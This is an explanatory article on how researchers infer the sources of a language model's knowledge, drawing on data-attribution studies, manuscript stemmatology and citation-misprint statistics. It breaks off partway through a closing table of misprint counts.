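# Inferring where a language model's knowledge came from: shared errors, frequency studies and data attribution

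## What does it mean for a model's knowledge to come from a document?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, the text it is trained on before its developers adapt it for use. A modern corpus holds trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. The finished model can answer questions about many documents, but it is often unclear whether it learned about a particular document from the document itself or from quotations, summaries and discussions of it. Work on this problem comes from several fields, including manuscript studies, privacy research and the branch of machine learning that traces a model's answers to training documents.

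### What training leaves behind

At each step of training, the model receives a batch of passages and, for every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The training program then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. If forty documents contain the sentence "the bridge fell in 1987", all forty shift the parameters in much the same direction, and the resulting parameters contain no record of which document caused which shift.

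A language model is too small to store all the documents it was trained on. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7,000 gigabytes. From experiments on hundreds of smaller models, they estimate that a model of this type can store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. If that rate holds for the larger model, it can store 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one five-hundredth of a bit for each token in the corpus. Models still memorize some passages word for word, but they can't memorize most of them.

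Asking the model for its source does not solve this problem. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Tracing the Data Trail*, that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data by default. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) describe models as often "oblivious to the source(s)" of what they know, because standard training has no step that ties a fact to its origin. To get citations, they had to add that step by putting an identifier into each of 100,000 artificial documents about fictitious people, then teaching the model to print the identifier beside its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) did the same with real web pages and scientific papers in *Cite Pretrain*. Their small models cited more reliably than GPT-4.1, a much stronger commercial model, although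 GPT-4.1 answered more of the questions correctly.

Huang and colleagues also cite earlier studies, from 2023 and 2024, in which 86% and up to 91.4% of the references that models gave unaided were made up. Newer models may well do better, but even a real reference proves little about where a model's knowledge came from, because a model citing from memory is still predicting likely text. For example, a model that learned everything it knows about a report from an encyclopedia can still cite the report, because the encyclopedia cites it in a footnote.

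### Primary and derivative documents

A primary document is the original text that sets out a fact, a wording or a method. A derivative document quotes, summarises, translates or comments on a primary one, and each kind passes on different things. A quotation keeps the wording, but usually of only a few passages. A translation keeps nearly all the facts but loses the wording. A summary keeps the main facts, drops most of the detail and may add mistakes. Commentary mixes the original's facts with judgements and outside information.

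Training data now also includes AI-generated restatements of documents. Huang and colleagues had a language model restate the facts of each document in many forms and trained on the result. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose German training data includes both machine-translated and synthetic text. Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

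Suppose a footbridge collapses in 1987, and a commission of inquiry publishes a 600-page report, R. An encyclopedia article of a few hundred words, S, summarises R, and hundreds of websites copy S. Both texts give the year and the cause, a cracked hanger (one of the rods that hold up the deck). R makes 43 recommendations, but S gives the number as 34. S also places the broken hanger on the west side of the bridge, while R places it on the east. R includes many details that S omits, such as the name of the inspector who first noticed the crack and, in an appendix, the designer's birthplace, Amsterdam. S is the original source of its two mistakes, although it took the facts of the accident from R.

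### Membership, entailment and influence

Someone who says a model's answer "came from" document R may be making any of three claims. Membership means R was in the training corpus. Entailment means R states or implies the answer. Influence means training on R changed the answer's probability.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, draw the line between entailment and influence with some care. Entailment is a relation between two pieces of text. If a different model gave the same answer, the same documents would support it. Influence belongs to one particular model, and they define it by comparison with a model whose training corpus lacked the document. For a question q, an answer a and a corpus D, one way to write the influence of R is

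log p(a | q, trained on D) − log p(a | q, trained on D without R).

Retraining a large model once for every document is impractical. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) instead train the finished model for one more step on the document and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. This can give a different result from removing the document and retraining. If the corpus has hundreds of copies of S, which already teach the year 1987, removing R changes almost nothing, but an extra step on R might still raise the probability of "1987". Unlike removal, the extra step can also be applied to a document that was never in the corpus.

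With R and S, each of the three claims can hold without the other two.

A document can be in the training corpus without supporting the model's answer or affecting it. Suppose the corpus contains R and all the copies of S, and the model answers 34 when asked how many recommendations the inquiry made. R does not support that answer, and the model would have given it with or without R. If the model fails to give R's figure, that is only weak evidence that R was not in the corpus. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model new facts in twenty successive rounds. The model later became unable to answer questions about some of them, but statements of those facts kept a median 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training. Where the model failed every strict question about a fact, 225 of its 327 wrong answers contained material from a fact it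 had learned later.

A document can entail a model's answer without being its source. Suppose the model gives the year as 1987, which matches document R, but the training corpus contained document S and not R. Checking the answer against R shows that it is correct, but not where the model got it.

Detecting influence alone requires the extra-step measure. The model answers "Dutch" when asked for the designer's native language. R does not mention his language and was not in the corpus, but a training step on the appendix with his Amsterdam birthplace could make "Dutch" more probable. Chang and colleagues found a similar case in a real corpus, where the document their method ranked as most influential for a man's native language gave only his birth in Amsterdam. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top-ranked document was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra.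 In a controlled test on an 8-billion-parameter model, a training step on a sentence that stated the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52% on average, while a step on a sentence the method had picked for influence raised it by 0.90%. The top-ranked documents stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer, so the gap may be smaller in today's systems.

### Why the route matters

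Copyright disputes show how one of the three claims can hold without the others. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI. According to Meese's *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (2025), the court held that a model reproduces song lyrics when it memorises them, meaning that it stores specific training text that someone can later recover. The court compared the lyrics with the model's outputs and ruled out coincidence because the songs were long and complex, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. In 2026 the same court ruled against the music generator Suno on similar grounds. In the view of The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), that decision directly contradicted a British ruling in a case brought by the picture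 agency Getty.

It may not matter much whether a model learned a song's lyrics from a songbook or a fan page, since the words are the same. An encyclopedia publisher has a harder task in showing that a model trained on its text, because the model could have learned the same facts elsewhere. Britannica sued OpenAI in March 2026 over nearly 100,000 online articles and, as The Next Web (2026) reported, concedes in its complaint that only OpenAI knows the full extent of the copying. Correct answers on the subjects of those articles would not show that a model had trained on them.

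Proving that a work was in the training data would not end an American case either. As of early November 2026, US courts had not settled whether developers may train on copyrighted work at all (Williams, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge analysed training on books separately from storing pirated copies (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*).

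Membership also affects the validity of benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare models. A high score is weak evidence of ability if the corpus contained the questions and answers. Derivatives make this hard to rule out, because a search for the exact question will miss a forum post that rewords it and works through the solution. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases. None met the audit's requirement for disclosing the overlap between training and test data, although some developers had reported checks on selected benchmarks.

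Sources also matter for reliability. Khalifa and colleagues want models to cite their training sources partly because web text is often inaccurate or out of date and users need some way to check it. Checking is harder in the bridge example because hundreds of websites agree on 34 recommendations, and a model may give that number with great confidence, but the websites all trace back to an encyclopedia writer's mistake.

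### What each level of access allows

How far an outsider can test the three claims depends on what the developer has released. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between access to a model's outputs, to its internal workings and to outside information such as its training data. For tracing where a model's knowledge came from, these give three practical levels of access.

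An investigator who can only ask a model questions and read its answers can still test entailment, given a copy of R, by comparing the answer with the text. Membership and influence have to be inferred from the model's behaviour. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the training corpus. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that measuring such a test's false positive rate, the main obstacle, requires a model identical to the one under investigation except that it never trained on R. An outsider does not know the rest of the corpus and could not pay for the training, so they cannot put an upper bound on that rate. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a fully open model, notes that the most capable models are available only at this level of access.

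Open weights are parameters that anyone can download. They are strictly more informative than answers, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, because anyone who has them can compute the exact probability of any passage. Some commercial services also return probabilities, so they provide more information than answers alone but less than weights. With the weights, an investigator can run the extra training step on R and so measure influence in that sense. Membership is still uncertain, since Morris and colleagues predict from their experiments that most modern models train on too much text for a reliable test of the average document. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, found that membership became testable for works that appeared four to eight times. It also showed that a mere difference in subject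 or genre can be mistaken for evidence of membership. Open weights also come with little information about the corpus. Of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined, 23 met the requirement for disclosing its size, but none disclosed enough for others to replicate the data.

When the corpus is open as well, an investigator can settle membership directly by searching it for R and S and counting the copies. The same search finds documents that give 43 and documents that give 34, so the entailment test extends from one report to the whole corpus. Measuring influence takes more work, such as training small models with and without R or applying data attribution methods to the full set of documents. A corpus described as "open" may also not be fully available. The developers of Soofi S promise an exact account of how much text each source supplied, but one of those sources is under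 commercial licence, and a widely used definition of open-source AI allows training data that developers document but cannot share. Fully open models are becoming rarer, according to *Apertus 1.5*, and they are less capable than other models. Much of what researchers can establish about origins therefore concerns weaker models than the ones people most want to know about.

### The question to settle

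We can only observe the behaviour of those stronger models, so it is useful to ask which observations would differ if a model had learned from S alone, from R alone, or from both.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for news articles in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*. They trained models under four conditions, with the exact article present or absent and, independently, with near-copies present or absent. They then applied a standard membership test, with a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on models that had seen neither. When a model had seen only near-copies, the test identified the exact article as a member 99.70% of the time. With paraphrases that shared few of the article's words, the figure was 10%, against a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. So if S quotes a passage of R, a test on that passage will tend to indicate that R was in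 the training data whether or not it was. Paraphrase also causes the opposite error, in which a test misses text that the model trained on in reworded form. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), membership tests that detected unmodified training text did far worse once the models had trained on a reworded version.

Answers about the bridge also differ in how much they reveal about their source. The year 1987 is equally likely under all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help distinguish them. The number 34 is expected if the model learned from S, but a model that learned from R alone would give it only if it happened to make the same mistake. The inspector's name is evidence against S alone, unless the model got it from a third document, perhaps a newspaper story about the inquiry. S alone and both together are the hardest to tell apart. Copies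 of S outnumber R by hundreds to one, so a model trained on both could still repeat S's version wherever the two disagree.

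## How do textual scholars work out which copy descends from which?

Before printing, a text survived only if people kept copying it by hand, and copyists made mistakes. For most ancient and medieval works, the author's manuscript and most of the early copies are lost, and the few later manuscripts that survive disagree with one another. To recover the author's words, an editor first has to work out how these manuscripts, called witnesses, descend from one another, and draw up a family tree called a stemma. The problem is similar to that of the bridge report, because scribes seldom named the copy they worked from and the editor has to infer it from the wording.

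### Why only errors count

The usual method is named after Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), a German classicist, though he contributed little to its central idea, according to Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020). Gaston Paris was the first to apply that idea systematically, in his 1872 edition of an Old French life of Saint Alexis.

Textual scholars group manuscripts by the errors they share. Shared correct readings aren't evidence of a close relationship, because scribes who copy accurately will agree even if their manuscripts have no common source later than the original. The University of Helsinki's *Common errors method*, an entry in an online lexicon, notes that the ancestor of all the copies "will already have contained these readings". An error began in one particular copy, so if two scribes are unlikely to have made it separately, scholars conclude that both inherited it.

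Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, for example, survives in three main manuscripts, now in St Gallen, London and Valenciennes. In one passage the St Gallen manuscript has *ac talibus* ("and such"), said of the men Claudius had murdered, where the other two have *actibus*, which makes no sense there. Editors conclude that the London and Valenciennes manuscripts descend from a lost copy with that mistake. All three manuscripts have the word for "fame" where Seneca named a vulgar stage farce, so they also share an older lost ancestor with that error.

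Paul Maas, another German classicist, turned the procedure into a set of rules in a short book of 1927 and an essay of 1937. (*Stemmatologisches* (Ziffer, 2021) published a one-page October 1935 draft of the essay, which contains Maas's earliest definitions.) He called the errors that reveal descent *Leitfehler*, "indicative errors", after the index fossils that geologists use to identify a period of the earth's history. Indicative errors have two different uses.

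A conjunctive error shows that two copies, B and C, are more closely related to each other than to a third. The University of Antwerp's *error (conjunctive)* gives, in English translation, Maas's condition that it must be "highly improbable that B and C committed it independently of each other".

A separative error shows that one copy does not descend from another. It is an error in copy A that is absent from copy B, and that nobody copying from A could have corrected unaided. If B had come from A, B would still have the error. For Maas, whether an error could have been corrected depends on what scholars of the time were able to do. In the translation given in the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)*, the editor must feel confident that the error "cannot have been removed by conjecture during that period".

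### A worked example

Suppose we have four surviving copies of a monk's note about the fall of a medieval bridge. They differ in six places, and in a seventh they all give the same odd date.

| Place | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feast day | St Martin's day | St Martin's day | St Martin's day | the saint's day |
| Month | May | May | May | May |
| After "the bridge fell" | nothing | nothing | "buy candles" | "buy candles" |
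| Cause | in the flood | in the flood | in the storm | in the storm |
| "Three men drowned" | Hugh, Wat and Adam | Hugh and Wat | Hugh and Adam | Hugh, Wat and Adam |
| The abbot's gift | "marks" | "marks" | "forty marks" | "forty marks" |
| Home of the masons | Caen | Caen | Rouen | Rouen |

The editor can first check whether any surviving copy is the source of another. C announces three deaths but names only two men, leaving out Wat. A later scribe might have noticed the gap but could not have guessed the missing name, so none of the other copies descends from C alone. B has lost Adam and D has lost the name of the saint, so neither can be the source of the others. A has lost the size of the abbot's gift. C and D preserve it, so they don't come from A.

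The remaining possibility is that B is a copy of A. B has both of A's mistakes, the month and the missing number, and adds one of its own, as Maas's rule requires. This doesn't quite prove that B was copied from A, because B would look the same if both came from a lost manuscript that A's scribe had copied perfectly. A scribe is much less likely to copy a long text perfectly, and sometimes there is physical evidence too. Roelli's handbook mentions a manuscript of Euripides with a speck of straw stuck to the page, which the scribe of another manuscript copied as a punctuation mark. The straw came loose only in 1960, when a scholar and a librarian were examining the page.

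An editor who accepts that B comes from A sets B aside, since its differences from A arose after A.

C and D both contain the words "buy candles", presumably a marginal note that a scribe mistook for part of the text. Two scribes are very unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so the error is conjunctive. It isn't separative, because A's scribe could have worked from the same faulty copy and left out words that obviously didn't belong. The omission of Wat is separative but not conjunctive. No scribe could have restored the missing name, but skipping a name in a list is so easy that two copies without Wat need not be related.

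Suppose the abbey's accounts survive and record payments to masons from Caen, which makes "Rouen" an error. Two scribes are unlikely to have made that error independently, so C and D descend from a lost copy, α. A scribe copying "Rouen" had no reason to change it to "Caen", so A does not descend from α.

All four copies put St Martin's day in May, although it falls in November. Unless the monk made this mistake himself, the copies inherited it from a shared lost ancestor, ω, which textual scholars call the archetype.

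```
          ω (lost)
         /        \
        A          α (lost)
        |         /  \
        B        C    D
```

The editor can now reconstruct much of ω. Where A agrees with only one of C and D, the other has departed from α, so ω named St Martin and all three drowned men. At the remaining places A differs from α, and the tree supports both readings equally. The missing sum, the candles and Rouen are still easy to settle, because in each case one reading is plainly wrong. But "flood" and "storm" both make sense, so the editor has to choose on other grounds. Forty more copies of D would not strengthen the case for "storm", since they would all go back to α, just as hundreds of websites that copy one encyclopedia article add nothing to its authority. A third independent branch would help, because two branches could then outweigh one. For the month, ω had "May", but the editor conjectures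 that the monk wrote "November".

### Where the method breaks down

The reasoning assumes that a shared error arose once, but scribes can make the same error independently. In Seneca's satire, the London and Valenciennes manuscripts also share *nimium* ("a lot") where the author wrote the rare word *mimum* ("mime"). Any scribe might replace an unfamiliar word with a common one that looks like it, so this agreement alone would not show that the manuscripts are linked. A long series of such weak agreements is less likely to be chance, and Trovato, writing in Roelli, accepts such a series as confirmation of a link that stronger errors have already established.

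Strong errors are scarce, however. Trovato reports Marchetti's study of five manuscripts of Dante's *Commedia*, each copied from a manuscript that also survives. Their professional scribes introduced a significant new error only about once every 800 lines. A single letter or lyric poem therefore rarely has enough errors to build a family tree of its copies.

A clever scribe can also remove the evidence of where his copy came from by correcting errors in his source, and an editor may then put the copy in the wrong branch. Slips of grammar are of little use as evidence because they are easy to correct. Scribes of medieval romances and other works in everyday languages changed their texts more freely than scribes of the Latin classics, and corrected more of the errors they found.

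Contamination, where a scribe draws on more than one manuscript, is a more serious problem. The scribe may pick readings from both of two manuscripts, or copy from one and then switch to the other. Trovato and a colleague found such switches in more than 15% of the manuscript transmission of the *Commedia*. Switches are easy to miss because if the errors that identify a scribe's source fall at lines 100 and 1,200, an editor can't tell from them that the scribe used a different source for lines 600 to 900.

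If a scribe mixes readings from different families throughout a copy, the copy shares errors with each family and can't be placed on a tree whose branches only divide. If the scribe compared his sources carefully and always chose the better reading, hardly any errors remain. The copy may then look like the best witness, although it derives entirely from the others. Maas knew of no remedy for this mixing: "No specific has yet been discovered against contamination".

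Later scholars were less pessimistic. Jacques Froger suggested in 1968 that editors count the conflicting agreements. If fifteen point to one family and one points to a rival, the probability in favour of the larger group is 15/16, or about 94%. The figure assumes that all sixteen agreements are equally strong evidence, which they seldom are, but it gives editors a reason to treat one source as the main one.

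Finally, a stemma shows only the relations among surviving copies. *On the Transmission of Texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2025) estimates that up to 60% of medieval French chivalric works and up to 99% of the manuscripts have been lost. With losses this large, the archetype may be centuries later than the original. For many Greek and Latin classics, it dates from the age of Charlemagne. The scribe of a surviving copy may also have taken correct readings from a branch that is now lost, in which case comparing the surviving copies won't reveal their source.

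### Bédier's objection

In 1890 Joseph Bédier edited the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short medieval French poem that survives in seven manuscripts. He sorted them into two families, but his teacher, Gaston Paris, reviewed the edition and argued for three. Bédier returned to the question in 1913 and 1928, and by then he had lost faith in the method. He had collected 110 published stemmata of French texts, and 105 of them had two branches at the top.

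The number of branches matters when they disagree, as with "flood" and "storm". With three branches the editor must usually follow the majority, but with two the editor is free to choose either reading. Bédier suspected that editors, without realising it, kept merging families until only two were left and they had that freedom. He recommended that they stop reconstructing lost originals and print one good manuscript, correcting only its obvious mistakes.

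One reply is that the loss of manuscripts produces two-branched trees even without any influence from editors. Guidi and Trovato tested this in an experiment described in Roelli's handbook. They took the known family tree of the printed editions of an Italian romance, which had three main branches and about thirty members, and deleted progressively more of it. Removing 10 to 30% made little difference, but when they removed 70 to 90%, the chance of ending up with two branches was at least 60%. Critics objected that printed books don't multiply the way manuscripts do.

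Camps and colleagues answered with a more general model, in which every existing manuscript has a small probability of being copied and another of being lost in each short interval of time. They simulated 10,000 traditions for each pair of copying and loss rates and drew the stemma that an ideal editor would reconstruct from the surviving manuscripts. Two-branched trees were common. In modern counts, 70 to 83% of real stemmata have two branches, a lower share than Bédier found. The three researchers consider the controversy settled.

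It may not be. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, notes that when this model is fitted to Old French romances, 65% of its trees have two branches at the top, compared with 77% of the trees editors have drawn. He also went through two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a German collection of late antique and medieval sources, and found a two-way split in 90 of 94 stemmata, though three editors drew 70 of them.

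He proposes a further cause of two-branched trees. If three scribes copy the same lost manuscript, sooner or later two of them will make the same mistake by chance, or one will change a word that the other two keep. An editor looking for the best-supported tree will take the agreement of those two as evidence that their copies are more closely related, and will draw two branches instead of three. This is more likely with a longer text. Editors can avoid the error by accepting a family only if it has more support than chance agreements would produce. On this account, Bédier was partly right, because although the loss of manuscripts explains most two-branched trees, the way editors work probably adds to them.

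### Tests on copies with a known history

Nobody can check the answer for real manuscripts, so researchers have made artificial traditions. For one, called Heinrichi, volunteers copied a Finnish text by hand from one another's copies while the organisers recorded who copied what. It has 37 witnesses and 1,208 places of variation, and it was the test set for a 2007 competition. Many of the programs researchers have tried on it come from evolutionary biology, where the task is to infer the family tree of species from shared changes in their DNA.

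Jurczak ran about ten methods on Heinrichi and scored each tree against the true one, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | builds the tree from overall differences between copies | 67.9 |
| Maximum parsimony | finds the tree that needs the fewest changes of reading | 81.7 |
| Bayesian inference | weighs trees by their probability under a model of change | 82.2 |
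| RHM | uses data compression to compare the words themselves | 77.8–83.1 |
| Semstem | a statistical method designed for texts | 81.1–83.9 |
| Exact optimisation | finds the best-supported set of compatible families | 79.1–82.3 |

The better methods are too close to rank, and the Bayesian run had not settled on a stable result. None of them recovered the true tree, even with complete records of the variants. The language model Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82.5 over six attempts with the same data. But language models justified their trees poorly. Jurczak checked 306 pieces of evidence that eight models cited, and only 63% were true of every witness named.

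Exact optimisation is Jurczak's own method. Each reading that some witnesses share proposes a family, and two families conflict if they overlap in a way that no tree allows. The program chooses the compatible families with the most support:

maximise Σ w(F) · y(F), subject to y(F) + y(G) ≤ 1 whenever F and G conflict.

Here w(F) is the number of places that support family F, and y(F) is 1 if the program keeps F and 0 if it does not. In the bridge example, four places separate A and B from C and D. The list of drowned men supports a rival family, A with D, because only those two have all three names. The program rejects this family because only one place supports it, against four for the other grouping. A and D agree on the list because both are correct, but the program doesn't need that information to reject the family.

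The program can't work out from shared readings where the top of the tree lies. The same four places would fit a history in which Rouen and the rest had the original readings and A and B shared the errors. The editor needed the church calendar, the abbey's accounts and common sense about candles to rule that out.

The *Lai de l'Ombre* is such a case. Its groups of copies are well supported, since each appeared in at least 98% of the trials in which Jurczak resampled the evidence. Bédier's two-family tree and the rival three-branch tree that Henri Quentin published in 1926 are essentially the same network with the top in a different place. Paris's three families conflict with that network. Counting departures from Bédier's edited text as errors favours one position for the top, with 276 shared departures against 258 and 255 for the other two, but all three positions tie if errors are departures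 from the majority reading.

Other editions show a similar pattern. For fourteen texts of the *Monumenta*, Jurczak tested whether the printed variants support the editor's division at the top of the tree. The variants supported four divisions, contradicted four, and were inconclusive for six. Groups lower in the trees were usually much more secure. The test covers only the variants that editors chose to print, and some editors had other reasons for their decisions, such as gaps in the text or the order of its parts. Still, close relationships between copies are evidently much easier to establish than how the text was transmitted early on.

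### From manuscripts to language models

Applying this method to a language model relies on an analogy, and the method's success with manuscripts is no evidence that it will work on models. The parts correspond fairly well. Training documents are the possible exemplars (the manuscripts a scribe might have copied from), the model is the witness, and its answers are the readings. A useful probe is a question about a point on which the possible sources differ.

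In the footbridge example, the encyclopedia article S gives 34 recommendations instead of 43 and puts the hanger on the west side instead of the east. A model that repeats both mistakes has probably learned from S or one of its copies. Neither error alone is strong evidence, because anyone can turn 43 into 34, and someone guessing between east and west will be wrong half the time. Studies of misprinted citations have tried to measure how often people make the same mistake independently, and researchers now ask a similar question about wrong answers that two models share.

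S omits the inspector's name, which works like a separative error because nobody could supply the name from S alone. The designer's birthplace would be a worse probe, because a model might infer a Dutch city from a Dutch surname.

The method is less useful for showing that a model learned from the commission's report, R. The figure of 43 is correct, so the model could have learned it from any document that repeats it. Only a mistake that the commission made and later writers corrected without comment would link a model to R the way 34 links it to S.

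The largest difference is contamination. The strict method fails when a scribe uses even two sources, and a language model blends very many, so it resembles a heavily contaminated witness. A model that makes none of the errors in S may still have trained on S and learned the right figures elsewhere, like the scribe who always took the better reading. A family tree is of little use for such a witness, but an investigator can still test individual links.

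Models do have advantages over manuscripts. A manuscript normally has one reading at each place, but a model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so traces of two sources can survive at the same point. An investigator who repeats a question may sometimes get 34 and sometimes 43. Researchers can also train small models on documents they choose, as Liu and colleagues did with news articles, and then test a method on models whose sources they know. The Heinrichi volunteers made the same kind of test possible for manuscripts.

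## How strongly does a copied mistake point to its source?

A conjunctive error links two manuscripts, but editors seldom quantify how strong the link is. *Read before you cite!* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2002) uses similar evidence, repeated misprints in scientific references, to estimate how many of the scientists who cite a paper have consulted it.

### Counting misprints

A citation database listed 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, and 196 of them had a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 distinct misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

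Call the total number of misprints T and the number of distinct ones D. Someone had to make each distinct misprint first, so the other T − D = 151 citers repeated a mistake already in print, presumably because they copied the reference from another paper. Nothing shows that the first 45 copied, so Simkin and Roychowdhury assumed that they had consulted the original. The share of citers who did so, r, is then

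r = D/T = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

The assumption about the first 45 is generous, because people who copy a reference can also add a misprint of their own. *Theory of citing* (2011) reaches the same figure without it. On average, other citers repeated each misprint (T − D)/D ≈ 3.4 times. If people copy correct references just as often, every reference taken from the original leads to 3.4 copies, so one citation in 4.4, or 0.23, comes from the original. Most of the people who cited the paper correctly would then also have copied the reference, from a list that had it right.

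### The copying model

For a more careful estimate, Simkin and Roychowdhury modelled how misprints spread. Each new citer finds the paper in the reference list of a randomly chosen earlier paper. With probability r, the citer takes the details from the original and so avoids any misprint in that list. Otherwise, the citer copies the entry from the list. In both cases, the citer makes a new misprint with probability M.

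Because the choice is random, common misprints spread faster than rare ones, so a few of them account for most of the repeats. M is the probability that a copier makes a new mistake. The data contain 45 new misprints in 4,300 citations, so M is about 1%.

After N citations, T of them misprinted, the next one will contain a misprint with probability

M + (1 − r)(1 − M) · T/N.

If the misprinted share of citations has settled at a constant level, this probability must equal T/N. Solving for r, with M = D/N, gives

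r = (D/T) · (N − T)/(N − D) ≈ 0.22.

The correction is small because misprints are rare. If copiers never make new mistakes, for instance because they cut and paste, the correction is zero and D/T is exact on average.

It matters more whether the share has really settled. The earliest citations were presumably correct, and misprints take time to build up. Starting from zero misprints, the model gives

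T/N = (M/x) · (1 − N^(−x)), where x = r + M − rM,

and the solution is r ≈ 0.17. At that value, misprints have reached less than four-fifths of their eventual share, so it takes more copying to explain the number already in print.

The same formula shows a flaw in D/T. Even if nobody had consulted the original, distinct misprints would be expected to make up about an eighth of all misprints for a paper with 4,300 citations, so D/T would give an estimate that 12% of citers had consulted it. The estimate would be lower for a paper with more citations. Simkin and Roychowdhury warn that a naive comparison could therefore make famous papers look less read than they are.

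### Did the citers copy, and had they read the paper?

The argument depends on few people making the same misprint independently. *Read before you cite!* puts the chance of two people doing so at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit. This is too low, because each of the four digits has only nine wrong values, which makes 36 possible misprints. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* (2005), a longer study by the same two engineers, uses one in 50. At that rate, chance would produce about four copies of a given misprint among 196, compared with the 78 observed.

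But the misprint that appeared 78 times may not have been the citers' mistake. It gives the page as 118, which is 1181 without its last digit. Stegmann (2002), in a mailing-list post also titled *Read before you cite!*, looked up five of the papers listed with this misprint and found that three had printed the page correctly, so the database had introduced the error in those three. Simkin and Roychowdhury later checked 88 misprinted entries against the articles themselves, found that 16 were correct there, and judged this much noise acceptable. It is a bigger problem if the false entries are concentrated in one misprint. Without the page-118 entries, 44 distinct misprints remain among 118 citations, and D/T rises to 0.37.

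Some repeats also came from authors who reused their own reference or a co-author's. Counting each such group once reduces T to 157 and raises D/T to 0.29.

Another objection is that citers who copied a misprint may still have read the paper. Muir (2002), in *Scientists exposed as sloppy reporters*, a news story for New Scientist, wrote that 151 scientists had copied misprints without reading the original. *Sloppy Science*, a Princeton CITP blog post, calls this a fallacy. The blogger had often read a paper one day and looked up its publication details elsewhere on another day.

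Simkin and Roychowdhury had anticipated the point. They argued that before the internet, someone who had the paper gained nothing by copying the reference, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably notice the mistake. They also defined a "reader" as anyone who took the details from the original or another trusted source. In the 2005 study, they added that not reading is the simplest explanation for copying, though it "can not be rigorously proved". That study's abstract no longer mentions reading and concludes that people copy 70–90% of scientific citations from other papers' reference lists.

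That study covered twelve physics papers, including the first, with between 397 and 4,301 citations each. D/T ranged from 0.12 to 0.58, and was 0.27 for all the misprints combined. The engineers ran the copying model a million times and recorded how often each value of r reproduced the observed number of misprints. The differences between papers were no larger than chance would produce. Assuming one value of r for all twelve papers, the median estimate was 0.18, with a 95% probability that r was below 0.34. This estimate doesn't allow for database errors or for authors who repeat themselves, so the real uncertainty is wider.

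Surveys suggest that people who copy a citation have often read the paper too. Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022), in *How status of research papers affects the way they are read and cited*, asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 of their citations. Respondents said they knew highly cited papers better than obscure ones, and the misprint studies used only highly cited papers. Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, found that 80 of 104 psychology and education researchers had not fully read every source they cited in a recent article. But someone who has read half a paper has still consulted it, so this does not confirm the estimate of about 20%.

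### The weight of one mistake

D/T describes a whole population of citers. To judge a single model, an investigator needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the model's mistake is if it trained on a particular source than if it didn't.

In the footbridge example, suppose that a model trained on the encyclopedia article S or a copy of it repeats the mistaken figure of 34 recommendations, instead of 43, with probability 0.7, and any other model does so with probability 0.1. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The likelihood ratio is

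0.7 / 0.1 = 7,

so the answer 34 multiplies the odds that the model trained on S by 7. If the odds were 1 to 4 beforehand, a probability of 20%, they become 7 to 4, or 64%. Any other answer multiplies the odds by 0.3/0.9, or one third, and the probability falls to about 8%.

The second probability, 0.1, limits the strength of the evidence. Even if every model trained on S repeated the mistake, the ratio could not exceed 1/0.1 = 10. For the side of the bridge, where a guess is wrong half the time, it can't exceed 2. If S had given the number of recommendations as 612, which nobody would arrive at by swapping digits, perhaps one other model in a thousand would give the same number, and the ratio could be as high as 1,000. Rare and arbitrary mistakes are therefore much stronger evidence than natural ones.

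Citation data show a similar difference. *Dissemination network of referencing errors* (Liang and Zhong, 2023) counted misprints in citations of two of the world's most cited papers, one by Lowry and one by Laemmli. It separated references with only the volume or only the first page wrong from "double errors", where both are wrong. The last column applies D/T to these counts.

| Cited paper | Error | Misprints (T) | Distinct (D) | D/T |
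|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowry | volume or page | 1,013 | 279 | 0.28 |
| Lowry | both | 665 | 370 | 0.56 |
| Laemmli | volume or page | 16,159 | 334 | 0.02 |
| Laemmli | both | 463 | 225 | 0.49 |

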